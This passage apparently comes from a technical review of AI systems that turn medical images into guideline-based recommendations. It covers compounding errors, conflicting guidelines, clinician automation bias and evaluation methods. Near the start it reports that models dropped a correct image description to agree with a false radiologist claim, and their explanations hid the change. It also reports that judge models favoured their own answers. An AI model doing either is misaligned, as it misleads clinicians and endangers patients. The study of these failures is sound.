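| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 43% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 8% | 77% |

The low figure for Opus 5 is encouraging because an image description from another model resembles tool output. But Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong, which suggests it mostly ignored the tool. A model that ignores the description can't correct its errors or benefit from it when it's accurate. The samples are also very small.

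The models' explanations rarely revealed the change. In one case, Opus 5 first described a normally domed diaphragm. After the false statement, it described the dome as lost, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". A clinician who read only the second explanation would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Guidelines that don't apply to the patient

An accurate description can also lead to the wrong guideline. *Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management* shows how common this could be. Researchers in Innsbruck ran three commercial detection programs on scans from 740 patients. A radiologist reviewed the nodules and kept the "actionable" ones, meaning real nodules that were not clearly benign. The researchers then applied the Fleischner rules to up to five nodules per patient.

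The rules covered only 26% to 28% of each program's nodules. They excluded most of the rest because of the patient's cancer or age. At this hospital, 70% of the patients had at least one recorded cancer, and 57% of the scans were for staging, which establishes how far a disease has spread. The rules would cover a larger share of nodules in an emergency department.

A query written from the image alone can't distinguish these patients. "Single solid nodule, 7 mm" describes both the accident patient and a woman under treatment for breast cancer, whose nodule may be a metastasis. She could wait up to a year for a scan because of a rule that doesn't apply to her. A better vision model or search wouldn't help, because her cancer diagnosis is in her medical history, which the query doesn't include.

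The patient's record can supply some of this information, but records have gaps. In Innsbruck, records listed 36% of patients as current or past smokers and had no smoking history for the rest. A program that treated "not recorded" as "never smoked" would put some smokers in the low-risk group.

### Contradictory sources

The British Thoracic Society's 2015 guideline covers all adults with incidental nodules, and the Innsbruck researchers could apply it to every actionable nodule. Adding it to the knowledge base would fill the gap in coverage but introduce conflicts with the Fleischner rules. For the accident patient's 7 mm nodule, the British guideline advises a CT at 3 months, while the Fleischner rules advise one at 6 to 12 months. For a 5 mm nodule in a low-risk patient, the British guideline advises a scan at one year, while the Fleischner rules advise no routine follow-up.

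A language model that receives both passages might follow one and leave out the other. It might also merge them into "repeat CT in 3 to 12 months", a range that neither guideline recommends. The merged recommendation could pass a citation check because each half of it has a real source.

In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how conflicting sources affect language models' answers. They took 1,476 medicines from Australian patient leaflets and asked six standard questions about each, such as how to use it and what its side effects are, for a total of 8,856 questions. They searched for research abstracts from 1975 to 2025 on each question, and found some for 1,074 of the medicines. Five language models then answered using five abstracts at a time, which the researchers chose in three ways. They scored each answer by its word overlap with the leaflet.

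| Abstracts given to the model | Average word overlap (ROUGE-1) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranked highest for relevance, variety and recency | 0.131 | – |
| Least contradictory | 0.118 | −9% |
| Most contradictory | 0.114 | −13% |

These averages come from the published results for each model. They don't match the paper's text, which gives a larger drop of 18.2%. Most of the drop also occurred with the least contradictory abstracts, so the main cause was probably that those abstracts were less relevant. Contradiction accounts for perhaps a quarter of the drop.

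Word overlap is also a poor measure of harm, because an answer with the wrong dose can share nearly all its words with the leaflet. The models tested were small, with at most 47 billion weights. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that contradictions make answers worse, and no evidence about how a current model would handle two conflicting guidelines. A hospital can avoid much of the problem by choosing one guideline for each group of patients. If it keeps two, the system should name both and show their advice separately.

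### Lost exceptions, doubts and grades

A recommendation can also go wrong by leaving out an exception, such as the footnoted ones for benign-looking nodules. In the Innsbruck study, 29% to 50% of everything the three programs marked was clearly benign, mostly small lymph nodes inside the lung and calcified nodules. A system that stored the size bands without the exceptions could recommend scans for many patients with these findings.

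The system can lose uncertainty between steps. Suppose the description of a 7 mm nodule reads "solid, possibly part solid". If the query keeps only "solid", the clinician sees one follow-up interval and no sign that a part-solid nodule would need its first follow-up scan in half the time. When an uncertain field could change the advice, the system should retrieve and show the recommendations for both possibilities.

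The strength of a recommendation is just as easy to lose, as the Bonn nodule prompt showed. Many guidelines distinguish strong recommendations, which suit nearly everyone they cover, from weak ones, which depend more on the patient's preferences. Of the nodules that the Fleischner rules covered in Innsbruck, 27% to 29% were in the group for which the recommendation is only to consider CT, PET/CT or a tissue sample. If the system wrote "biopsy at 3 months" for these nodules, a citation check might still pass it, since the guideline passage mentions the tissue sample and the interval. Software can prevent this by copying the guideline's verb and grade from the passage's labels.

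### How errors add up

Multiplying the accuracy of each step gives a rough estimate of 0.52 for the whole chain. This uses 0.62 for the description, from Qmed Asia's test on retinal photographs, 0.88 for retrieval, from Lin and Du's search for the right guideline page, and an assumed 0.95 for the recommendation.

0.62 × 0.88 × 0.95 = 0.52

By this estimate, about half of patients would get the right advice. Improving the description, the weakest step, would help most. Raising its accuracy to 0.80 would raise that share to 0.67, while a perfect recommendation step would raise it only to 0.55.

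The calculation makes several assumptions:

- **Every step has to be right.** An error anywhere leads to wrong advice.
- **Each rate applies to cases that the earlier steps got right.** Lin and Du used typed questions, so their rate may not hold for queries written from correct image descriptions.
- **The guideline applies to everyone.** If it applied to only 80% of patients and the system didn't check, the result would fall to 0.41.

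The second assumption matters because developers usually measure each step separately, over all cases. All three steps would succeed for 45% of patients if no two failed on the same patient, but for 62% if the search and the recommendation failed only where the description was wrong.

The first assumption is often false because a wrong label can still lead to the right recommendation. Neighbouring grades of a disease may share one recommendation, just as nodules of 6 mm and 8 mm share a row. If half of the wrong retinal labels led to the same advice as the right ones, the effective accuracy of the description would be 0.81 and the product would be 0.68. In the INFORM-CT liver test, 14 of the 106 correct recommendations came from a path that contained an error.

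How much an error matters also depends on the guideline. Under the British rules, the three Innsbruck programs assigned significantly different shares of nodules to a scan at one year (7%, 14% and 5%), but their recommendations did not differ significantly under the Fleischner rules. The researchers point to the narrow 5 to 6 mm band in the British rules, where a small difference in measurement changes the advice. But the programs did not all find the same nodules, so measurement may not fully explain the difference.

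Growth calculations can magnify small errors. The British guideline uses the volume doubling time, which estimates how long a growing nodule takes to double in volume:

doubling time = t × ln 2 / ln(V₂ / V₁)

Here t is the time between two scans, and V₁ and V₂ are the two volumes. Suppose a nodule measured 200 cubic millimetres on the first scan, and the second scan came 200 days later.

| Second volume | Doubling time | British advice |
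| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 mm³ | 621 days | Stop surveillance |
| 260 mm³ | 528 days | Biopsy |
| 285 mm³ | 391 days | Treat |

The first two rows differ by 4% in the second volume. In Innsbruck, the share of growing nodules with a doubling time over 600 days was 17% for one program, 74% for another and 36% for the third. Each percentage is based on about 30 nodules, and the intervals between scans also differed.

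Finally, the product counts all errors equally. Describing a harmless 5 mm nodule as 6 mm may lead to an extra scan, while describing a 9 mm cancer as 7 mm may delay treatment by months. Two systems that both score 0.52 could therefore differ greatly in safety.

### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

Clinicians can reject a recommendation, but a convincing citation makes that less likely. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, first on their own. They then saw the answer from CORA and the passages it cited. CORA is a RAG system that searched 72 European guidelines and a textbook. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could change their own.

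The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table covers the cases where CORA's advice could have changed the result.

| Case | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CORA right, physician wrong: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
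| CORA wrong, physician right: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't vary the citations, so questions with convincing citations may have been harder in other ways. The gap is still large enough to take seriously.

The danger may be greater in a system that starts from an image. When CORA was wrong, its passages could not have proved its answer, and a very careful reader might have noticed. But with the misdescribed 9 mm nodule, the passage does support the recommendation, so a clinician can read it closely, judge it correctly and still be misled.

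The problem remains even when readers can see the image. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar test in which nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries on scans marked by a real AI, with some of the marks false.

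| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right → wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable: no AI → false AI mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least | 80% → 20% | 63% → 23% |
| Moderate | 81% → 25% | 60% → 47% |
| Most | 82% → 46% | 63% → 63% |

Experience helped in both studies, though even the most experienced mammogram readers did much worse after wrong suggestions. Family doctors who use a guideline system for retinal photographs would probably be closer to the least experienced readers.

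Doctors trained to use AI may still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included judging AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors given suggestions with errors in three of the six cases scored 73%, while those given error-free suggestions scored 85%. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the lack of correct suggestions in those three cases.

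Clinicians don't defer to AI in every setting. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed each mammogram after a first reading by either AI or a person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from AI rather than a person. Overall accuracy was still lower when AI read first (81% versus 85%) because the AI raised more false alarms. Second readers' explicit job is to check the first reading, which may explain some of their independence.

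### Whether a visible description helps

A text-based guideline system shows the clinician which findings it used and which passage it chose. This should make errors easier to catch than if the system gave only a diagnosis or a mark on a scan, and the evidence offers some support for that.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test. Concept bottleneck models first detect features that people can understand, then use only those features to choose a label. In one experiment, people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its label were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who also saw features such as "time pressure". Over all the emails, the two groups did about equally well. Across this experiment and a second one on bird photographs,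 with 705 participants in total, the approach helped only when the task felt difficult, the features were easy to identify and people changed them.

By those conditions, nodule size should be a good field to show a radiologist, who can measure it again. But the participants were not clinicians, and expertise may matter. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments on skin disease in which lay people followed AI too readily after reading explanations, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

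Correcting a model's description of an image can improve diagnosis. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), replacing the model's wrong descriptors with the right ones raised the diagnostic AUROC by 0.139 for lung nodules, but by only 0.011 for breast masses. However, the researchers already knew which descriptors were wrong, and finding them is the clinician's main difficulty.

In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students assessed chest X-rays with help from a model that was right 70% of the time. Written explanations made them rely on the model too much, but adding a heat map of the relevant area reduced this overreliance. When the model's conclusion was wrong but its explanation was largely accurate, the explanation misled people into agreeing. A guideline recommendation with one wrong field among several correct ones could have the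 same effect.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to different kinds of advice from GPT-4 on 20 cases with CT or MRI images. Advice with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no advice, a larger gain than from a diagnosis alone or a list of five possible diagnoses. The researchers say the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time with it and 25% to 31% of the time without it. Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without.

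The list of five diagnoses did worst. When the first diagnosis on it was wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. This weakens the case for showing results for several possible diagnoses side by side as a safeguard against a wrong one. Radiologists may stop looking for a diagnosis that isn't on the list.

People may also distrust an output without acting on their doubts. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that matches each claim in an AI answer with evidence from its sources. The 26 researchers who used it trusted the AI less than they did with ordinary citations, but they edited its text in much the same way, partly because they were short of time. The format people prefer is not necessarily safe. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians, who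 gave their best ratings to a written report with a box on the image, yet half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

For the 9 mm nodule, the clinician could enter their own measurement before seeing the system's 7 mm. That alone might not be enough, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first and still abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to support the wrong advice. The software could also compare the two measurements and, if they differ, withhold the recommendation until the clinician has resolved the difference.

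## Testing the parts and the whole on stored cases

A hospital can run the system on past cases for which experts have agreed on the right answers, and find many of these errors before the system affects any patient. The test should score each step as well as the final recommendation, because a low overall score doesn't show which step to fix. Stored cases can't show how clinicians will respond to the advice, so the hospital needs a separate study to learn that.

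### The test set

The core of the test set should be consecutive local cases, meaning every eligible image from a fixed period, because staff who pick cases by hand tend to pick clear ones. Local cases come from the hospital's own scanners and patients, and the models' training data is unlikely to include them.

A consecutive series may contain few unreadable images or rare diseases, so the hospital should add more such cases. It should report the added cases separately because they would distort the overall error rate.

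| Group | Examples | Correct result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consecutive cases | Every chest CT from three months | The recommendation that the experts agreed on |
| Extra normal images | Healthy retinas | No finding and no follow-up for one |
| Unreadable or wrong images | A blurred photograph; a knee X-ray sent as a chest X-ray | Abstention, with the reason |
| Cases no stored guideline covers | A blocked retinal vein; a lung nodule in a 25-year-old | A statement that no stored guideline applies |
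| Rare but serious findings | Melanoma | The recommendation that the experts agreed on |

For each case, the system should receive only what the record contained on the day of the scan, because a later biopsy result would reveal the answer. The reference recommendation should follow the guideline version now in the knowledge base, even if the doctors followed an older one at the time.

Each case needs a reference description, a gold passage and a reference recommendation. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable procedure for a German guideline on mouth cancer. Two reviewers independently took the answer to each question from the guideline, and a senior consultant helped settle disagreements. For image cases, radiologists or other specialists would write the description in the same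 way. None of them should see the system's output first.

Using the original report as the correct answer saves time, but the report may contain errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 reference notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average per note was about 11 in one collection and 7 in the other. Radiology reports may be more accurate than these notes, but a hospital should check them against the images before treating them as correct.

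Experts also agree more on some questions than on others. Kim and colleagues found agreement of 0.76 on whether a passage supported a statement and 0.51 on whether a statement was factually correct, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The hospital should therefore record disagreements and accept either answer where the experts still differ after discussion.

The people who write the reference answers should preferably not grade the system. In *Evaluation of a retrieval-augmented generation system* (Fukui, Kawata and colleagues, 2025), three staff members graded answers about nuclear medicine scans, and the one who had helped write the questions scored some systems differently from the other two.

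### A measure for each part

| Part | Measure | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description | Sensitivity for a finding | Images where the system reports the finding correctly / images that have it |
| Description | Specificity for a finding | Images where the system correctly doesn't report it / images without it |
| Search | Recall at k | Cases with the gold passage in the top k results / cases that have a gold passage |
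| Recommendation | Coverage | Required statements in the answer / all required statements |
| Whole system | Correct recommendation rate | Cases with a correct recommendation / all cases |
| Whole system | Weighted harm | Sum of the severity weights of all errors / all cases |

Suppose 60 of 300 chest scans show a lung nodule. The system reports a nodule in 51 of these scans and in 12 of the other 240. Its sensitivity is 51/60, or 85%, and its specificity is 228/240, or 95%. The hospital should calculate both for each finding, because an average over all findings can hide poor results on a rare one. For nodules, it should also measure how often the size band in the description is correct.

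Recall at k depends on what counts as the gold passage. Lin and Du's search found the right page far more often than the right paragraph, table or flowchart step. If a recommendation depends on an exclusion printed elsewhere, a search should count as a hit only when it finds both passages.

For the accident patient with the 7 mm nodule, the required statements might be:

- Repeat the CT.
- Do so after 6 to 12 months.
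- The advice on a second scan depends on the patient's cancer risk.
- The rule doesn't apply to patients with a known cancer.

An answer with three of these four statements has 75% coverage, whether it omits the last statement or the interval. Experts should therefore mark in advance which statements are essential, and count a recommendation as correct only if it contains all the essential ones and adds nothing harmful. Abstention is correct when the reference answer calls for it. The hospital should count needless abstentions separately, since a system that always abstains makes no harmful recommendations.

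The weighted harm formula needs a severity scale. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) adapts one from an American index of medication errors. The example below uses invented weights and counts for two systems tested on the same 300 cases.

| Possible harm | Weight | Errors by system A | Errors by system B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No plausible effect on the patient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
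| No harm, or extra monitoring only | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Temporary harm that needs treatment | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Permanent harm or death | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted harm per case | | 30/300 = 0.10 | 30/300 = 0.10 |

System B gives correct recommendations in 98% of cases and system A in 93%, yet only B makes an error that could kill someone. Their weighted scores are equal, but different weights would favour one or the other. The hospital should therefore set the weights before the test and publish the counts as well as the score.

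Graders also need written rules for rating severity. Fox and colleagues found that two language models agreed barely better than chance on how serious missing details were, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, two models reached a kappa of 0.66, although the models and the details differed from those in the first comparison.

### Finding the fault by substitution

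A substitution test replaces the output of one part of the system with a correct version and measures how much the recommendations improve. The example below uses invented numbers for 200 cases.

| Description | Passages | Correct recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System's own | System's own search | 110 (55%) |
| Expert's | System's own search | 150 (75%) |
| Expert's | Gold passage supplied | 180 (90%) |
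| System's own | Gold passage supplied | 124 (62%) |

Using an expert's description yields 40 more correct recommendations, and also supplying the gold passage yields another 30. The language model makes the remaining 20 errors even with a correct description and the right passage, so those errors come from the recommendation step.

In the last row, supplying the gold passage without correcting the description adds only 14 correct recommendations, because many cases still have the wrong size or diagnosis. In this example, a developer would gain little by perfecting the search before improving the descriptions.

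These gains are net figures. If an expert's description corrects 48 recommendations but makes eight others wrong, the gain is 40. Those eight are worth examining, because the system may originally have reached the right advice through two errors that cancelled out, or the expert may have worded the findings in a way that the search handled badly.

To keep the comparison fair, the expert should fill in the same fields as the system and nothing else, because an extra line of patient history would make the description step look worse than it is. The gold passage should also be a whole table row, supplied with the usual number of other passages. A passage that said only "6–8 mm: repeat CT after 6–12 months" would practically give the model the answer.

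Vollmer and colleagues ran part of such a test with 50 typed questions on the mouth cancer guideline. On a scale from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-V3.2's answers scored 4.08 for accuracy without the guideline, 4.44 with retrieval and 4.96 when the model was given the correct section. The gain from 4.08 to 4.44 could be due to chance. The search had a recall at five of 92%, which suggests that the right section was missing from the top five results for about four questions.

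Those four misses can't explain the whole gap between 4.44 and 4.96. Over 50 questions, the gap comes to 26 points, and four questions could lose at most 16. At least 10 points must have been lost on questions where the search found the right section, but the model used it poorly or the other passages distracted it. A developer who measured only recall would not have seen these losses.

The same approach can test the effect of a wrong diagnosis. *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance*, a rheumatology study, tested each model with and without retrieval, and with and without the diagnosis supplied. An image-based system could similarly be run once with its own label and once with the correct one.

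### Removing, swapping and editing

Other tests change the input in a way that has a known effect on the right answer.

| Change | Correct result |
| --- | --- |
| Remove the image | The system stops and reports that the image is missing |
| Swap in another patient's image of the same kind | The description matches the new image |
| Change the described size from 7 mm to 9 mm | The advice changes to considering CT, PET/CT or a tissue sample at 3 months |
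| Change "7 mm" to "7.0 mm", or reorder the fields | The advice stays the same |
| Change the described side from left to right | The interval stays the same, and the new side appears throughout |
| Change "no known cancer" to "known cancer" | The system no longer applies the Fleischner rules |

Swapping images is necessary because some models that use images kept about half of their answers even when the correct answer had reversed. The hospital should swap images only within the test system, so that a mismatched image can't reach a patient's record. The edits to size, side and history test only the steps after the description. Testing whether the vision-language model measures correctly requires real images with known sizes, including some close to 6 and 8 mm.

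Harmless edits serve as a control. Suppose the system changes its advice in 80 of 100 cases after an edit that should change it, and in 15 of 100 after a harmless one. Some of the 80 changes may also be random, so the difference of 65 percentage points is a better measure of the system's responsiveness than the first figure alone. Ghafouri used a similar design to test language models that check the work of clinical software. She planted one error in a copy of each correct record, then subtracted how often a model flagged only the correct record from how often it flagged only the faulty copy.

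### Separating search errors from answer errors

In *RAG-X*, Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026) propose a method that needs no substitution. It sorts each answer by whether the search found the reference answer and whether the language model's answer adhered to the retrieved text. They tested it on 59 questions about American guidelines for preventive care, using a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the top three passages.

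| Category | Search found the answer | Model's answer adhered to the passages | Share of questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective use | Yes | Yes | 49.2% (29) |
| Information blindness | Yes | No | 8.5% (5) |
| Lucky guess | No | Yes | 33.9% (20) |
| Correct rejection | No | No | About 8.5% (5) |

The system answered 71% of the questions correctly, but the search found the answer for only 57.6%. Some correct answers must therefore have come from the model's training. The average adherence score was still high (0.84), so it did not reveal the problem. In a guideline system, an answer that came from training could have a citation that doesn't support it, and it might become wrong when the guideline changes.

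The category names are partly misleading, because the sorting doesn't check whether an answer is correct. "Effective use" and "lucky guesses" together make up 83% of the questions, but only 71% were answered correctly, so at least seven of the 49 answers in these two categories must have been wrong.

The test for whether the search had found the answer was also approximate. It accepted exact matches, a large overlap in words or a high similarity between embeddings. A passage with the wrong number could pass, and a correct passage in different words could fail. A hospital can avoid both problems by having experts mark the gold passages and by sorting cases by whether the recommendation was correct:

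| | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold passage found | Probably sound; check the citation | Look at the description and the recommendation step |
| Gold passage missed | Right for an unsupported reason | Look at the description, the query and the search |

RAG-X can also show where the search retrieves redundant passages. The first two passages overlapped substantially for 22% of the questions, and only the second contained the answer for just 6.8%. In a guideline search, removing near-duplicates could make room for a passage that states exclusions.

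### What automatic scores measure

Developers often use RAGAS or similar tools to score answers without experts. Faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports, has the same limit as a citation check, because advice based on a wrong nodule size can still score 100%. *Evaluating Factual Density in Multi-Source RAG* (2026) adds that such scores don't test whether the passages were the right ones to retrieve. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes another RAGAS measure, context recall, which requires a reference answer because it measures the share of that answer that the passages cover.

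*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows that a faithfulness score can mislead. The study used DeepEval, which counted a claim as faithful if the passages didn't contradict it. A model given no passages scored 0.978 because there was nothing to contradict. With passages, every search method scored between 0.893 and 0.902, so the score couldn't separate good searches from bad ones.

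How well automatic scores agree with human ratings also depends on the material. *RAGXplain* (2025) cites the RAGAS developers' figure of 0.95 for agreement on faithfulness, which they measured on Wikipedia text. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used a newer model and found a correlation of 0.83 between RAGAS and human ratings of faithfulness, but on only 50 general questions.

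Fukui and colleagues found much weaker correlations on hospital manuals. RAGAS scores correlated with staff ratings at 0.19 to 0.61 for the accuracy of answers and at 0.10 to 0.46 for the retrieved passages. The grading models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, are now old, and the staff agreed only moderately with one another, which limits how high the correlations could be. Ranking the systems by RAGAS score gave much the same order as ranking them by staff rating, so the scores may help a developer choose between versions, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a particular answer is safe.

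### Language models as judges

A developer can also write grading instructions for a language model, which researchers call a judge. A judge can grade faster than a doctor. *Artificial Authority* cites a study in which a judge took 22 seconds to grade a summary of a patient's records and doctors took about 10 minutes. The agreement between the judge and the doctors was 0.82.

LLM judges do best with fixed categories and clear rules. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93% agreement with doctors when both sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into the same four categories. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies and found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation but 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. Doctors agreed with one another only moderately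 on complex reasoning, so some of the disagreement comes from the task itself.

Judges are particularly weak at detecting omissions, which make many recommendations unsafe. Fox and colleagues gave judges pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. Across eight designs, judges scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact. When a fact was missing, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

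In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much the same with answers to patients' questions. Their judges separated complete answers from incomplete ones with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers. Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reasons only 25% of the time.

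Listing the required facts and checking each one helps to detect omissions, but not well enough. In tests by Fox and colleagues, two versions of this method flagged 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of the complete notes. Both versions had to work out the required facts from a transcript. The judge's task should be easier with a hospital's test set, because experts have already written the required statements.

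A judge also needs the evidence. Ghafouri tested six judges on records of software that looked up patient data and placed orders. Given only the final answer, the judges flagged 56% of the correct records and couldn't detect errors that left the answer unchanged. Given the patient data and the software's actions too, they flagged faulty records 75 percentage points more often than the correct copies. A judge for a guideline system would similarly need the expert's description and the gold passage as well as the recommendation.

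Medical training didn't make the judges safer. MedGemma 27B missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. Using MedGemma to judge a system built on MedGemma adds another risk, because models from one family can share gaps in knowledge. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* reports that 36 of the 49 studies did no bias testing.

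Some newer general models favour their own answers when used as judges. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), three models ranked clinical answers that experts had also ranked. The correlation with the experts' rankings was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. The judges still generally agreed with the experts on which system was best.

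Judges can also be too lenient or too strict. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and adding judges didn't correct this. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of three models was stricter than the expert panels. A hospital therefore has to check a judge's ratings against those of the hospital's own experts. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking each criterion separately, and cites a study in which the best of five judges matched human ratings on only some of 11 criteria.

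In *CLExEval* (2026), researchers gave judges 142 answers that experts had already failed and counted how many the judges passed. A hospital could run the same check with the harmful recommendations from its own test.

A judge's scores can agree closely with experts' scores and still be misleading. In the study by Vollmer and colleagues, the judge's accuracy scores correlated with the experts' at 0.81. But the experts could tell which answers came from retrieval 98.5% of the time, even after the researchers removed the citations. If the experts favoured those answers, the judge's scores may reflect the same bias. The researchers therefore gave most weight to measures that software could calculate from the search logs.

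A hospital can likewise run much of its test with ordinary software, which can compare nodule size, passage number, type of scan and follow-up interval with the reference answers. A judge is more useful for free text, such as whether an explanation mentions the cancer exclusion. Combining methods also catches more errors. In Ghafouri's test, a rule-based checker found 71% of the planted errors, a majority of the judges found 87%, and the two methods together found 97%.

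Experts should still read every recommendation in the main test set, because most of a judge's warnings are false when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of records contained an error, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

### How many cases

If a test finds no harmful errors, their true rate may still be above zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* describes the rule of three, which estimates that if an event doesn't occur in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit for its rate is about 3/n.

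The rule follows from the chance of seeing no errors. If the true rate is p, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% and solving for p gives the exact limit, which also appears in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases without a harmful error | Rule of three | Exact limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
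| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

If the system makes no harmful errors in 300 cases, its true rate of harmful errors could therefore still be about 1%. At that rate, a hospital that used the system for 20,000 images a year would get about 200 harmful recommendations. One harmful error in the 300 cases would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. Researchers plan drug safety studies in the same way. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* set the size of its main group at 1,250 patients so that finding no liver problems would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000.

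The calculation assumes that the cases represent future patients and that the graders would notice a harmful error. If experts read only the answers that a judge had flagged, they wouldn't see any harmful errors the judge had missed. The calculation should also use only the consecutive cases, because the added ones don't appear at the rate they would in practice.

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many patients have the disease, not on the total number of patients. If 15 of 300 skin photographs show melanoma and the system recognises all 15, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18%. This is the main reason to add rare but serious cases. Accuracy estimates are also uncertain. If the system makes the correct recommendation in 80% of 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 74% to 86%.

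### Patient groups, scanners and repeated runs

An overall score can hide a site where the system works badly. Suppose the system gives correct recommendations in 180 of 200 cases at a main hospital and 24 of 40 at a smaller clinic. The overall rate is 85%, but the clinic's is 60%. The hospital should report results by site, scanner model, age and sex, and by skin colour for photographs of skin. It should choose these groups before testing, because with enough comparisons some groups will look worse by chance.

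Each group also needs a large enough sample of its own. If only 20 of the 300 cases came from one scanner and none had a harmful error, the true rate on that scanner could be as high as 14%. The hospital can collect more cases from that scanner or exclude it when the system is first used. It shouldn't rely on a judge to compare patient groups without checking the judge for bias, since only one of the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review tested judges for demographic bias.

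The hospital should also run each case several times, because the same image can produce different descriptions. Three runs of 300 cases give less information than 900 separate cases, because results from the same case tend to be similar. Vollmer and colleagues asked each model 50 questions three times each, and differences between questions accounted for 71% of the variation in accuracy scores. At that level, a standard correction for repeated measurements reduces the 150 answers from one model to the equivalent of at most about 62 answers to separate questions.

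Repeated runs show how consistent a system is. Suppose two systems are each right in 90% of runs. One always fails on the same 10% of cases, so it gets 90% of cases right in all three runs. The other fails at random, so it gets only about 73% of cases right in all three. The first system's errors are easier to find and fix, while the second may pass a single test on a case and fail on the same case in the clinic. The hospital should therefore report how many cases were right in every run, and count a case as harmful if any run produced a harmful recommendation.

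## Clinical studies, regulation and monitoring

Once a system has done well on stored cases, hospitals can check in stages for problems that may arise in a working clinic. Images may arrive late or come from an unfamiliar scanner, and clinicians may misuse the advice.

| Stage | Who sees the output | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
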